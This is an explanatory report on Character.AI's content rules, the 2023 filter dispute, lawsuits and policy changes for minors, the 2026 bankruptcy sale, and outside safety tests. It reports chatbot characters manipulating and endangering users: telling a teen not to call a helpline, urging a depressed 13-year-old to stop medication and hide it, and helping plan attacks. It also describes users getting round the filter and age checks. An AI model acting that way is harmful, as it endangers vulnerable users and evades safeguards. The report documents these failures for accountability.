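# Character.AI's Community Guidelines and Content Policy, 2023 to 2025

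## How Character.AI works, what its rules say, and the 2023 dispute over its sexual content filter

Character.AI is a chatbot platform where people create AI characters, share them and chat with them by text. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in November 2021 and released a public test version in September 2022. The founders designed their first chatbots for jobs such as travel planning, programming advice and language tutoring, according to The Decoder's *Unicorn startup Character.AI struggles with waifus and copyrights*. Users instead filled the site with characters from films, games and anime, and during 2023 it reached about 16 million characters and more than 200 million visits a month.

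Character.AI sets its rules in two documents. The Terms of Service are the contract a user accepts at sign-up, and the Community Guidelines are a shorter public list of what users may create and say. In 2023, users protested that the company policed sexual content too strictly. From October 2024, when the complaint in Garcia (2024) blamed the company for a teenager's death, parents argued in court that it did too little to protect children.

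### How a character produces a reply

A user creates a character by filling in a form. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education website, lists a name, a profile picture and a description among the fields, and the quick version of the form takes less than a minute. An advanced version allows a longer definition, which can include the character's background and sample dialogue. Creators can keep a character private or publish it for others to talk to.

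A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, generates the characters' replies. When a user sends a message, the platform gives the model the character's settings and the recent conversation, and the model generates a plausible next line. The reply also depends on any profile the user has written about themselves and on the star ratings people have given the character's earlier answers.

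The conversation strongly affects how a character behaves. If a creator builds a character to play a word game and a user starts talking about something else, the character may well go along. Characters also had short memories in the early days. *CharacterAI*, an article on the fan-maintained wiki Fanlore, put their memory at about 20 messages in early 2023.

A rule for such a platform therefore has to cover the character's public description, the user's messages and the model's replies. A description can break a rule before anyone opens a chat, for example by passing the character off as a living person. A user can break one by asking where to buy drugs. The model's reply can break one even when the creator and user have both followed the rules, because neither of them writes it. Yet most of the Community Guidelines address users. ConductAtlas' *Wellbeing and Self-Harm Content Prohibition*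 points out this mismatch in the self-harm rule. A company can warn or suspend people who break the rules, but to stop a model from breaking them, it has to change the model or block the output.

### The text of the guidelines

ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them, captured the Community Guidelines on 11 May 2026 and found the same text on 21 October. It later withheld many of the clauses it had published and logged these changes as corrections, so some caution about the exact wording is warranted.

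The sexual content clause in that version opens with "Keep things appropriate". It bans illegal sexual content, child exploitation or abuse imagery, grooming, sexual extortion, and "pornographic content, and nudity". ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content* entry treats the clause as a ban on all sexually explicit content. It adds that US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, regardless of its guidelines. The clause does not mention romance, flirting or kissing. It leaves the filter, the software that checks messages during a chat, to determine where romance becomes pornography, and most of the 2023 dispute was about that line.

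The guidelines permit discussion of self-harm, suicide and eating disorders but forbid "Promotion, glorification, or encouragement" of them. They also forbid "extreme fitness content and body shaming" that could encourage an eating disorder. A character who talks about suicide does not automatically break this rule, so moderators have to judge the conversation as a whole rather than search for particular words.

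The violence clause is the hardest to apply. It encourages "Bold storytelling" and then prohibits "any promotion or depiction of real-world violence, torture, gore", along with animal abuse, terrorism and extremist ideologies. The clause bars gore in a horror story if "real-world" modifies only "violence", but allows it if "real-world" modifies the whole list. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content* entry on violence adopts the second reading and treats fiction as permissible, but notes that the document never defines where fiction ends and promotion begins.

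Two clauses deal with how people treat one another. The hate clause covers material that is "hateful, demeaning, dehumanizing", or that promotes discrimination or violence on grounds such as race, religion, gender, disability, sexual orientation and age. The harassment clause covers bullying, threats, sexual harassment and "repeated unwanted messages". That last phrase fits messages between people on a social network better than messages from a character in a chat the user chose to open.

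Users may not "impersonate public figures or private individuals", or use a person's name or likeness without permission "or outside of permissible contexts". ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition* notes that the guidelines do not define those contexts. A creator therefore cannot tell from the text whether they include, for example, parody or a history lesson with a dead president. A separate clause, recorded in ConductAtlas' *User Privacy Protection Obligation*, protects other people's personal information.

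The illegal-activity clause prohibits "real-world instructions, facilitation, or promotion" of illegal goods, services or activities, including attempts to buy or sell drugs. The term "real-world" leaves room for a fictional character to be a smuggler, as long as the chat does not teach smuggling. The guidelines also forbid attempts to manipulate the system or bypass its safety features, so evading the filter is itself a violation.

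Character.AI's rules address professional advice in one line: "Don't seek to receive or provide medical, legal, financial, or tax advice". ConductAtlas' *Professional Advice Prohibition* found this type of clause on only two of the 325 platforms it followed. Most companies disclaim responsibility for what a chatbot tells people about their health, whereas Character.AI prohibits users from asking. The line includes no matching rule about what a character may answer.

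### Which parts can be dated

ConductAtlas began capturing the guidelines only in May 2026, so its archive does not include the 2023 version. The evidence for earlier years comes from the company's statements to users and reporters.

The company's statements indicate that it has banned pornography continuously since early 2023. In January 2023 its team told users on Reddit that pornographic content was against the terms of service, in a post that PiunikaWeb (2023) quoted that April. In the summer of 2024 a spokesperson told 404 Media for *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* that such content broke both the terms and the community guidelines, so guidelines under that name existed by then. The May 2026 text still bans pornography, along with nudity, grooming and sexual extortion. It is unknown whether the rules always listed the other three.

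Some of the 2026 text must be newer than 2023, because it describes a separate, more restricted model for users under 18 and a weekly activity report for parents, both introduced after the October 2024 lawsuit. No dated copy shows when the company added the clauses on eating disorders, extremism, impersonation and professional advice. They may be as old as the guidelines, or the company may have added them in response to the lawsuits and press reports of 2024 and 2025. The 2026 wording is therefore not reliable evidence of the rule that a particular user broke in 2023.

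### How the company enforces the rules

The first layer of enforcement is built into the model. ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure* reproduces the passage of the guidelines that describes the company's models as "designed with filters and limits to prevent inappropriate outputs". If this layer works, the model avoids forbidden material and the user sees no intervention.

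An automated filter checks the chat and can block a user's message or remove the model's reply. ConductAtlas' *User message blocked for community guidelines* records the notice that appears when a message is blocked. According to Fanlore, fans in 2023 wrote a browser script that displayed the removed replies. This suggests that the filter at the time hid text the model had already written.

Character.AI has a separate process for removing characters. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI*, the company said it removes them both on its own initiative and after user reports, and adds them to blocklists meant to stop people from recreating them. A list of names can miss variations, and TechRadar found that characters with slightly altered names had survived one round of removals.

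Human reviewers look at some of the content that software and users flag. The guidelines mention "both automated moderation and human review" but don't explain how a case passes from one to the other, how long it takes, or which parts of a private chat a reviewer can open.

The guidelines end with a list of sanctions. The company may remove content, issue a warning or suspend an account, and in serious cases "permanently ban users or report them to law enforcement". ConductAtlas found no appeal procedure in the document. An undated petition, *Remove the "Timeout" Feature on Character.ai*, complains of a penalty that is not on the list, a 24-hour lockout after a single message that set off the filter. The company has not confirmed the petitioner's account.

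### Minimum age and app rating

The May 2026 Terms of Service, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Age Restrictions and Minor User Exclusion*, set the minimum age at 13, or 16 for people in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. Until late 2025, the company relied on the birthdate users entered at sign-up and did not check it.

A parent who is suing Character.AI recalled, in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), that Apple's app store in 2023 listed the app as suitable from age 12, a year below the minimum in the company's current terms, and presented it as fun and safe. This account rests on the parent's memory, not the store's own record. Hwb, which advises Welsh schools and families, considers the content unsuitable for anyone under 18.

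### The filter dispute of 2023

According to Fanlore, the company added its sexual content filter shortly after the September 2022 launch, which mattered to early users because they had tried the platform without it. Some accused the company of hinting at sexual uses in its first advertising and then turning against the people it had attracted. Fanlore's evidence for this is a Reddit complaint from January 2023, which shows what users believed but does not establish that the advertisements hinted at sexual uses.

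Users wanted an "NSFW toggle" (for "not safe for work") that would let them turn the filter off. PiunikaWeb reported in April 2023 that a petition for one had gathered more than 20,000 signatures in three months. *Remove NSFW Filters from Character.AI* (2023), a milder petition opened on 8 November, accepted that the platform should be safe and respectful but asked for a more flexible policy, arguing that people differ over what is unsafe for work. The Decoder reported that one protester took the message "Free the waifus" to Shazeer's house in Palo Alto, using a fan word for female anime characters.

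Users had a stronger case against the filter's false blocks than for allowing pornography. Fanlore's contributors complained that the filter blocked kissing and other harmless affection but allowed extreme violence. It also missed sexual material that avoided explicit words. Fetish scenes about being swallowed whole generally passed, and according to a newspaper report cited on Fanlore, a website devoted to that fetish referred more visitors to the platform than any other site. Some users advised others to write scenes of sexual coercion, because a character can resist in language that is not explicit. The moderators of one unofficial forum eventually banned such talk. The filter evidently reacted more to the words in a reply than to what was happening in the story.

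Many users also blamed the filter for characters that forgot the plot or drifted into nonsense. Fanlore notes that this was unproven and that the developers never confirmed it. A memory of 20 messages would by itself explain much of the forgetting.

In its January 2023 post, the company refused the toggle, writing that pornography "will not be supported at any point in the future". It described NSFW content as a wide category whose boundaries it was still evaluating. It conceded part of the complaint about fiction and promised to support more kinds of character, since "villain Characters should not always be calm and polite". The official Reddit forum did not allow discussion of the filter, and users set up two unofficial forums where they could share complaints and ways around it.

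The passages quoted in the press cover the company's position more fully than its reasons, but there is a good case for the position. The terms already excluded pornography, and the app was open to young teenagers. Because the app didn't check birthdates, any 14-year-old could have turned on an adults-only setting by entering a false birth year. Events at Replika, a rival companion app, also gave the refusal some support. Replika had allowed erotic roleplay and then restricted it in early 2023, and 404 Media reported that many of its users fell into crisis when characters they had known for months or years rejected them. A company that never offers erotic roleplay avoids this harm. But these reasons don't justify blocking a kiss between two adult characters, and better detection would have fixed that problem without an adults-only setting.

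Speaking in 2023 about the company's purpose in general, Shazeer said of users and the technology, "They can decide what to do with it." The filter was in some tension with this remark because the company made that decision for users on sexual content.

PiunikaWeb predicted that Character.AI would bring back the toggle to make money, as a perk for subscribers. Some users said they would pay for it. The $10-a-month subscription that the company launched in May 2023 offered faster replies and let subscribers skip the waiting room, but it did not include an unfiltered version. Users who wanted one moved to less restrictive services such as Chai, or later to sites like Chub.ai, where people share characters built to ignore such limits.

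Complaints about false blocks returned in the summer of 2024. Users told 404 Media that their characters had turned curt and repetitive, and many of these users did not use the site for erotic roleplay. One user's character, based on the *Street Fighter* fighter Juri Han, would no longer fight. The company replied that it had made no major changes and that some users might have been included in a test of new features. Its spokesperson also repeated the January 2023 refusal to allow pornography almost word for word.

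## The Setzer lawsuit and the changing rules for minors, October 2024 to November 2025

Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February. Over the next 13 months, the company tightened its rules for minors several times and finally withdrew its main feature from everyone it identified as under 18.

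### What Garcia alleged

Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida on 22 October 2024, according to the court record. Press accounts disagree about the date. In written testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) cited an amended complaint of 9 November 2024 and the company's motion to dismiss it, dated 24 January 2025.

Garcia alleged that Setzer began using the app in April 2023, soon after turning 14, and grew attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen. According to the complaint, the characters drew him into sexual conversations while he withdrew from school and sport. Garcia also alleged that the Daenerys character brought up suicide again after he had mentioned it, and urged him to come home to it in their last exchange. The parties settled, so no jury weighed these allegations.

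Garcia's complaint focused mainly on the app's design, treating it as a defective product that the company had offered to children without adequate warnings or safeguards. The company already banned pornography, so a stricter written rule would not have addressed the complaint. Setzer, at 14, was also old enough to hold an account. The company had to either change what the model would say to minors or decide that they should not talk to it in this way.

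### The changes in order

| Date | What changed for minors | Nearest legal event | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Crisis pop-up, adjusted model, new disclaimer, notice after an hour | Garcia's complaint, the same day | Unlimited open-ended chat, unchecked birthdates |
| 12 December 2024 | Under-18 model; around the same time, a narrower choice of characters | Texas families' lawsuit, 9 December | Sorting by declared age |
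| 25 March 2025 | Parental Insights | Motion to dismiss Garcia's case still pending | No parental view of the chats |
| 29 October 2025 | Two-hour daily limit; age assurance announced | Senate bill, 28 October | Open-ended chat for about four more weeks |
| 24–25 November 2025 | End of open-ended chat | None on the day | Stories |

The October 2024 update added a pop-up that pointed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases about self-harm or suicide. For minors, the company adjusted the model to make sexual or suggestive replies less likely. It also revised the disclaimer in every chat to say that the character was not a real person, and began notifying users after an hour on the platform.

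The company published the update on the day Garcia sued, but it presented the measures as part of six months of investment in safety staff and did not mention the case. Software changes of this kind take more than a day, so the filing cannot have prompted the work. The company may have known that a lawsuit was coming, but the shared date does not prove it. The update did little about the length or intimacy of the conversations, which were central to Garcia's account, and a teenager could close the notice and keep chatting.

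Two Texas families sued Character.AI on 9 December 2024. They alleged that a character had described self-harm to a 17-year-old boy with autism and expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents over limits on screen time. They also alleged that the app had exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexual content. On 12 December, the company announced separate models for teenagers and adults, and Texas's attorney general opened an investigation of Character.AI and other technology companies.

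The company said it had been developing the two models for about a month. If so, the work began after Garcia's lawsuit and before the Texas one. The Texas case may then have affected when the company announced the model, but it cannot be the reason the company began building it.

The under-18 model set tighter limits on replies, especially romantic ones. The company also stopped minors from editing a character's replies, a feature that let users add material the model would not produce. The company's software was therefore stricter with teenagers about romance than its published guidelines were. But the company still sorted users by declared age, so a 15-year-old who entered an adult's birthdate got the adult model.

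The company also gave under-18s a smaller set of characters to search, without those connected with sensitive or mature subjects. This could keep a teenager from coming across a character with an obviously sexual description. It was less effective against characters that had harmless descriptions but went along when a user raised such subjects, and it did not cover characters that teenagers created themselves.

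Character.AI released Parental Insights, which it had promised in December 2024, on 25 March 2025. The feature sends a parent a weekly email with the teenager's average daily time on the platform, the characters the teenager talked to most and the time spent with each. The email does not show what anyone wrote, so a parent cannot tell from it whether the teenager has discussed suicide with a character.

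Privacy is a reasonable argument for leaving the messages out of Parental Insights reports, since a teenager may want to ask about something, such as sexuality, that would be unsafe to raise at home. A more serious limitation is that the teenager has to set up the report by entering a parent's email address, so the families most likely to receive it are those in which the child is already willing to be open about using the app. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in state court on 8 January 2026, alleged that the platform "lacks parental controls". That is fair if a control must let a parent stop or restrict a chat, because Parental Insights only provides reports.

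### The ruling on speech

The company argued in its motion to dismiss that the First Amendment barred Garcia's claims. It said a character's replies are expression, like the dialogue in a film or video game, and that users have a right to receive them. If the court had agreed, it would have been hard for anyone to sue over what a character said.

Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motion on 21 May 2025. She allowed the company to invoke its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the model's output as speech, because the company had not convinced her that words strung together by a language model are expression. At this point in a case, a court assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that chatbot output is unprotected or that the company caused Setzer's death.

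Conway also let the product liability claims proceed, but only to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction mattered for the company's rules on minors because the lack of an age check is part of the app's design and is hard to defend as speech.

In June the company asked for permission to appeal immediately, calling the question a "novel legal issue". MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) summarised the company's argument that the order could affect millions of Americans' ability to get information from AI. The argument has some force, because a rule that chatbot output is never speech would also let a government censor a chatbot's answers about politics. But Garcia's case did not need such a broad rule, because a court can require an age check or a warning without deciding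 which opinions a chatbot may express.

Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kentucky's Attorney General later argued that it does not cover Character.AI's replies, because the company's own model writes them. Users help set up the characters, which complicates this argument, but they do not write the replies.

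### Pressure in the autumn of 2025

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. More families sued Character.AI the following week, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died by suicide in November 2023. Garcia testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September.

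California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October. From January 2026 it required operators to keep a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators also had to remind users they knew to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and had to take steps to keep sexually explicit material from them. A similar New York law requires reasonable steps to detect suicidal thoughts and periodic reminders that the user is talking to an AI, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

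Neither state ordered companies to stop open-ended chat with teenagers. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further on 28 October 2025, when they introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages.

### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI announced the next day, 29 October, that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually reduce that limit. A gradual reduction makes sense for users who had talked to the same character every day, though the company did not describe it as a treatment for dependence. Replika's users had reacted badly when their characters changed abruptly, as the previous section described.

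In the announcement, the company said it was responding to recent news reports and questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter and how open-ended chat might affect them even when content controls worked perfectly. It also cited feedback from safety experts and parents. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing the steps as, in many respects, "more conservative than our peers".

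The company's own acknowledgment is direct evidence that regulators influenced the decision. The evidence that the lawsuits influenced it is circumstantial. They were expensive, the May ruling had allowed Garcia's to proceed, and new ones had been filed six weeks before the announcement, but the company did not name them as a reason. The Senate bill is the least likely influence, even though it came only a day before the announcement. It had not passed, and a company is unlikely to design an age-assurance system and a four-week transition in a day.

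The company changed its position considerably when it said that chat might be a problem "even when" controls work. In every earlier revision, it had assumed that teenagers could safely talk to characters if it filtered the replies well enough. It now accepted that the conversation itself might do harm, for instance by replacing sleep or friends, which a list of forbidden topics cannot address.

The policy also made age assurance necessary, since minors could otherwise evade the ban by entering a false birthdate. The company said it had built its own model to estimate whether a user was an adult and would combine it with outside tools, including those of Persona, an identity-verification firm. Such a system can catch some people who lie at sign-up, but it will also mistake some adults for teenagers, and those adults will have to prove their age or lose the feature.

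Under-18s kept access to other features, and the company promoted Stories as an alternative to chat. In Stories, a user picks characters and a premise and steers the plot through choices. The format gives a teenager less room to confide in a character, the danger Garcia described, but it does not by itself remove sexual or violent material. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged that Stories let minors set up scenes of violence and of explicit and romantic relationships.

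Kentucky's complaint also alleged that children could still reach open-ended chat by using a fake birthdate or other known workarounds. If that is right, the age-assurance system was failing at its main purpose. The passage includes no test results or failure rate, so it does not show how many attempts this took. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the case as the first state suit over harm from a chatbot.

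Forty attorneys general made a similar criticism in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they objected that the restriction applied only to users the company correctly identified as minors, that users could get around it, and that it did not cover Stories. They added that it was voluntary and "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". The last objection is hard to answer, because no statute or court order required the company to keep open-ended chat closed to teenagers.

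It is unclear how many minors Character.AI failed to identify. The states, citing Kentucky's complaint, said that users had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by 13 March 2025, and that more than 2.1 million of these, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. The figures come from the company's own records, but they count accounts rather than people, and some users probably had several. The under-18 figure also excludes children who claimed to be adults. The states considered it likely that the company had misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data, which is plausible after three years of unchecked birthdates, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

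### Settlement, bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and those of other families. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that the amount was undisclosed. Because of the settlement, no jury would decide whether the app's design had contributed to Setzer's death. Kentucky sued Character.AI within days of the agreement.

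On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. According to Bot Mutiny, the company cited high costs, potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. Harrison Dupré noted that it had also never earned enough to cover the cost of running its platform.

The 40 attorneys general filed their notice two days later. They did not formally oppose a sale, but they told buyers what the states would expect. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces the states' concerns to investigations that several of them began after Garcia's lawsuit. The states had tried to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy but, in their words, "could not reach agreement".

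According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the states wanted any buyer to accept these conditions:

- age assurance that does not rely only on declared birthdates, and restrictions on minors' open-ended chat
- safeguards for users in crisis
- removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys
- no misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human
- a privacy programme, and advertising opt-outs that work across a user's devices
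- no training of models on chats beyond what users and parents validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale

The first condition would make the November 2025 policy an obligation. Several of the others deal with what happens to the conversations afterwards, a problem the earlier revisions had hardly addressed.

The company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to open the bidding on 14 November, one day after that firm was incorporated. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the opening offer was $10 million in cash and that the agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use or pass on user data. The company tried to keep the buyer's backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made disclosure a condition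 of letting the bid open the auction, and that the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

By then the coalition, which had earlier issued a warning, had grown to 42 attorneys general and objected to the sale. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) criticised the plan to sell private chats "with no safeguards". The coalition asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wanted the court to pause the sale of the AI models as well, until it knew whether the company had built them on data it had no right to use.

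Whether the company promised users not to sell their data remains in dispute. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that it had, but Bot Mutiny read the privacy policy as making no such promise. This matters because the states had cited a bankruptcy safeguard, a privacy ombudsman, that Bot Mutiny says applies only when a company has promised not to transfer the data.

The auction produced a better price. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won a separate set of assets. Character.AI said that adults' accounts and chat histories would move to the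 new owner so that adults could keep using the service. In an important concession, it said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would be transferred.

This meets much of the states' minimum demand on children's data, but like the chat ban, it depends on uncertain user ages. The announcement does not explain how the company will identify under-18 accounts. The company could still transfer the chats of a child it has classed as an adult, or of someone who confided in a character at 15 and has since turned 18, although the states had objected to the sale of any chats that users created as minors.

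Smirks and Pangs has said it will maintain the platform's safety and privacy standards. The announcement does not mention any term that would require it to keep open-ended chat closed to minors. As of 5 December, the sale still needed approval from Judge Brendan Shannon. A hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

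## Suicide, eating-disorder and school-shooting characters: the rules and what testers found

In the last three months of 2024, reporters at Futurism, a technology news site, repeatedly searched Character.AI for characters that its rules prohibited and found them without much trouble. Advocacy groups, academics and a television programme ran their own tests over the following year.

The Terms of Service that the reporters quoted already banned most of what they found. Harrison Dupré reports in *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* that the terms had prohibited glorifying or promoting self-harm and suicide since at least October 2023. By November 2024 they listed eating disorders as a form of self-harm, and by December they also banned "excessively violent" content and the promotion of terrorism or violent extremism.

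### Suicide-themed characters

Harrison Dupré reviewed the platform about a week after the October 2024 safety update and found dozens of characters with public profiles about suicide. Some romanticised it. Others claimed expertise in suicide prevention, although there was no sign that a professional had built any of them. The most used character, modelled on one from a video game, showed 1.5 million chats. Its profile offered support to people with suicidal thoughts, but its opening message placed the user in a suicide scene.

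A character that comforts someone in distress does not break the guidelines, but it is much harder to defend one whose profile advertised a "dream of a shared suicide" and gave the character's age as 15.

In a first round of 16 conversations with characters that promised help, the company's new crisis pop-up appeared three times. It responded to a few exact phrases and missed many equally plain statements of intent. When it appeared, the reporter could ignore it and keep chatting. When asked for a suicide hotline, one character argued that the user did not need other people. The article does not give the age on the test account, though the reporter told one character that they were 15.

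The company did not answer Futurism's questions, but after it received them, the pop-up began appearing in response to more phrases. This suggests that the company could improve detection within days. All the profiles the reporter had found were still active when the article appeared. The company also did not comment before Futurism published a separate article on characters that act out self-harm.

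Kelly Green, a suicide researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the characters and the conversations. Green worried that the more time a person spends thinking about suicide, the more they reinforce those thoughts. If so, a long suicide roleplay could harm a vulnerable user even if the character never encouraged them to act, and a rule against "promotion" would not cover it.

### Pro-anorexia characters

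In November 2024, Futurism set the age on its test account to 16 and used simple keyword searches to find characters related to eating disorders. Several posed as weight-loss coaches, one of them with more than 13,900 chats. The reporters gave a height and weight at the low end of the healthy range. One coach approved of a goal that would have left the user dangerously underweight, and another told the user that a healthy weight was too high. A third character, a "virtual boyfriend" with more than 2,600 chats, claimed to support people with eating disorders but told the user not to call a helpline or trust doctors.

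These characters broke the rules more clearly than most of the suicide-themed ones. One profile described its character as anorexic, so a moderator could have caught it without opening a private chat. The article does not mention a warning or block during any of these conversations.

This time the company replied through a crisis public relations firm, promising to review the characters Futurism had flagged and remove those that broke its terms. It said its staff moderated "the hundreds of thousands of Characters created on the platform every day". It then removed some of the flagged characters, including the two coaches, but others stayed up, as did similar characters that Futurism had not flagged.

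The company's own staff could have run the same keyword searches, so the number of new characters is a weaker excuse for missing these, although it is a fair reason for missing some.

Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating disorder prevention at the University of Michigan, told Futurism that nobody had properly studied the effects of pro-anorexia chatbots. But older pro-anorexia content raises the risk of disordered eating, and Sonneville thought a chatbot's "dose" was probably high because the conversation continues and adapts to the user.

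### School shooters and their victims

For Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (December 2024), reporters used an account listed as belonging to a 14-year-old and could open every school-shooting character they found. Some characters put the user in the middle of an attack. Others imitated real killers, often as friends or boyfriends, or imitated the children they had murdered. The youngest victim was six, and that child's character showed nearly 16,000 chats. The reporters also typed explicit statements about wanting to attack their own school, which did not trigger the filter.

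One creator had published more than 20 characters, almost all of them young murderers, and said they were for "educational and historical purposes". They included one gunman in the care of a babysitter and another as "the perfect gentleman". These are hard to describe as educational, though a character that taught the history of a massacre might well be acceptable under the rules. Whether such fan fiction promotes violent extremism is more debatable, and Futurism wrote only that school shooters would "seemingly" fall into that category.

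The home page also began recommending more of these characters to the 14-year-old's account, including one, based on a Columbine gunman, that had more than 157,400 chats. Recommending such characters is a more serious failure than hosting them, because a teenager could come across one without searching for it.

The company did not reply to Futurism, but it deactivated the versions of the Sandy Hook gunman that the reporters had flagged. It left up two other versions by the same creator, the creator's account, and characters based on other killers. Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025) reported in January that the company had since removed the characters. But in February, Futurism's *Character.AI Says It's Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* (2025) reported that many were still active and that the 14-year-old's account had received an email invitation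 to chat with a character based on a school shooting in Serbia.

Futurism searched again in March 2026 and found characters based on several of the same killers. One account had 24 characters based on real murderers, all with the killers' names and pictures. Character.AI had known about the problem for 15 months by then, so these results are stronger evidence of poor enforcement than the first ones. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, called the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive", and the history of these removals supports that description.

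The March article also reported a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The testers asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. Characters on Character.AI helped with target locations and weapons 83.3% of the time, and Futurism called the platform the worst offender of the ten.

None of this shows that a character has caused an attack. Peter Langman, a psychologist who studies school shootings, told Futurism that a chatbot would not make someone violent but might "lower the threshold" for a person already moving toward violence. Researchers at GNET, a network that studies extremism and technology, warned against overstating the link to real violence, since many users may simply be morbidly curious.

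### What the chat counts measure

The chat counts show that people used these characters, but not how many. According to Wei, Zhang and Tyson's *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, the number on a profile can count messages or whole chat sessions, depending on the platform. On Character.AI it probably counts messages. Futurism reported that the creator of the 20 murderer characters had personally logged 244,500 chats, which would be about 300 a day since the site opened. A character with 1.5 million chats may therefore have had far fewer than 1.5 million visitors.

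ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) puts the number of characters on the platform at 18 million, so the dozens that Futurism found are a tiny fraction. Still, some of them were popular, and the company's own recommendations led to others. The share of teenagers' chats that involved such characters is unknown.

### Tests by two advocacy groups

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested Character.AI with advice from a mental health laboratory at Stanford's medical school. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) is dated 10 April, four months after the company introduced its under-18 model. The testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and adults to try to draw out several kinds of harm, including violence, manipulation, verbal abuse and self-harm.

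The results were mixed. The model refused many prompts from teen accounts, and most characters at first steered talk of violence in a positive direction. Characters generally responded to obvious signs of self-harm with a hotline number or something else suitable, but often failed to do so when the signs were subtler. When one tester described hearing voices, not eating and other symptoms of mania, a character that had earlier shown concern became enthusiastic about the tester's plan to get away from other people. Another tester described abuse by a father, and the character threatened to take "extreme measures" against him. For some testers, the protections on teen accounts seemed to disappear in voice conversations.

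Common Sense Media rated the risk "Unacceptable" and recommended that nobody under 18 use the platform. The published examples show serious gaps, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A company spokesperson told The Markup that Character.AI took safety seriously and had added a protection to detect and prevent conversations about self-harm (*Kids should avoid AI companion bots—under force of law, assessment says*, 2025). The company did not respond to the test results.

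ParentsTogether Action, a US family advocacy group, and Heat Initiative, another campaign group, counted harmful replies. Adult researchers set up accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. The 12-year-old's account gave an age of 13, the youngest the site accepts. For each child, the researchers chose ten characters that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions.

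The researchers talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five minutes. They dropped 24 characters that gave repetitive or perfunctory answers and talked to the other 26 for another 30 to 60 minutes each. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes. They counted each reply with harmful content as one interaction, however many sentences it had.

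| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The categories on violence, self-harm and mental health, which also cover drugs, alcohol and bullying, make up 156 of the 669, or just under a quarter. In one example, a *Star Wars* character encouraged a 13-year-old with depression to stop taking prescribed medication and hide this from her parents. In another, a character based on a football star called it "understandable" that a boy's father wanted to shoot up the factory that had fired him.

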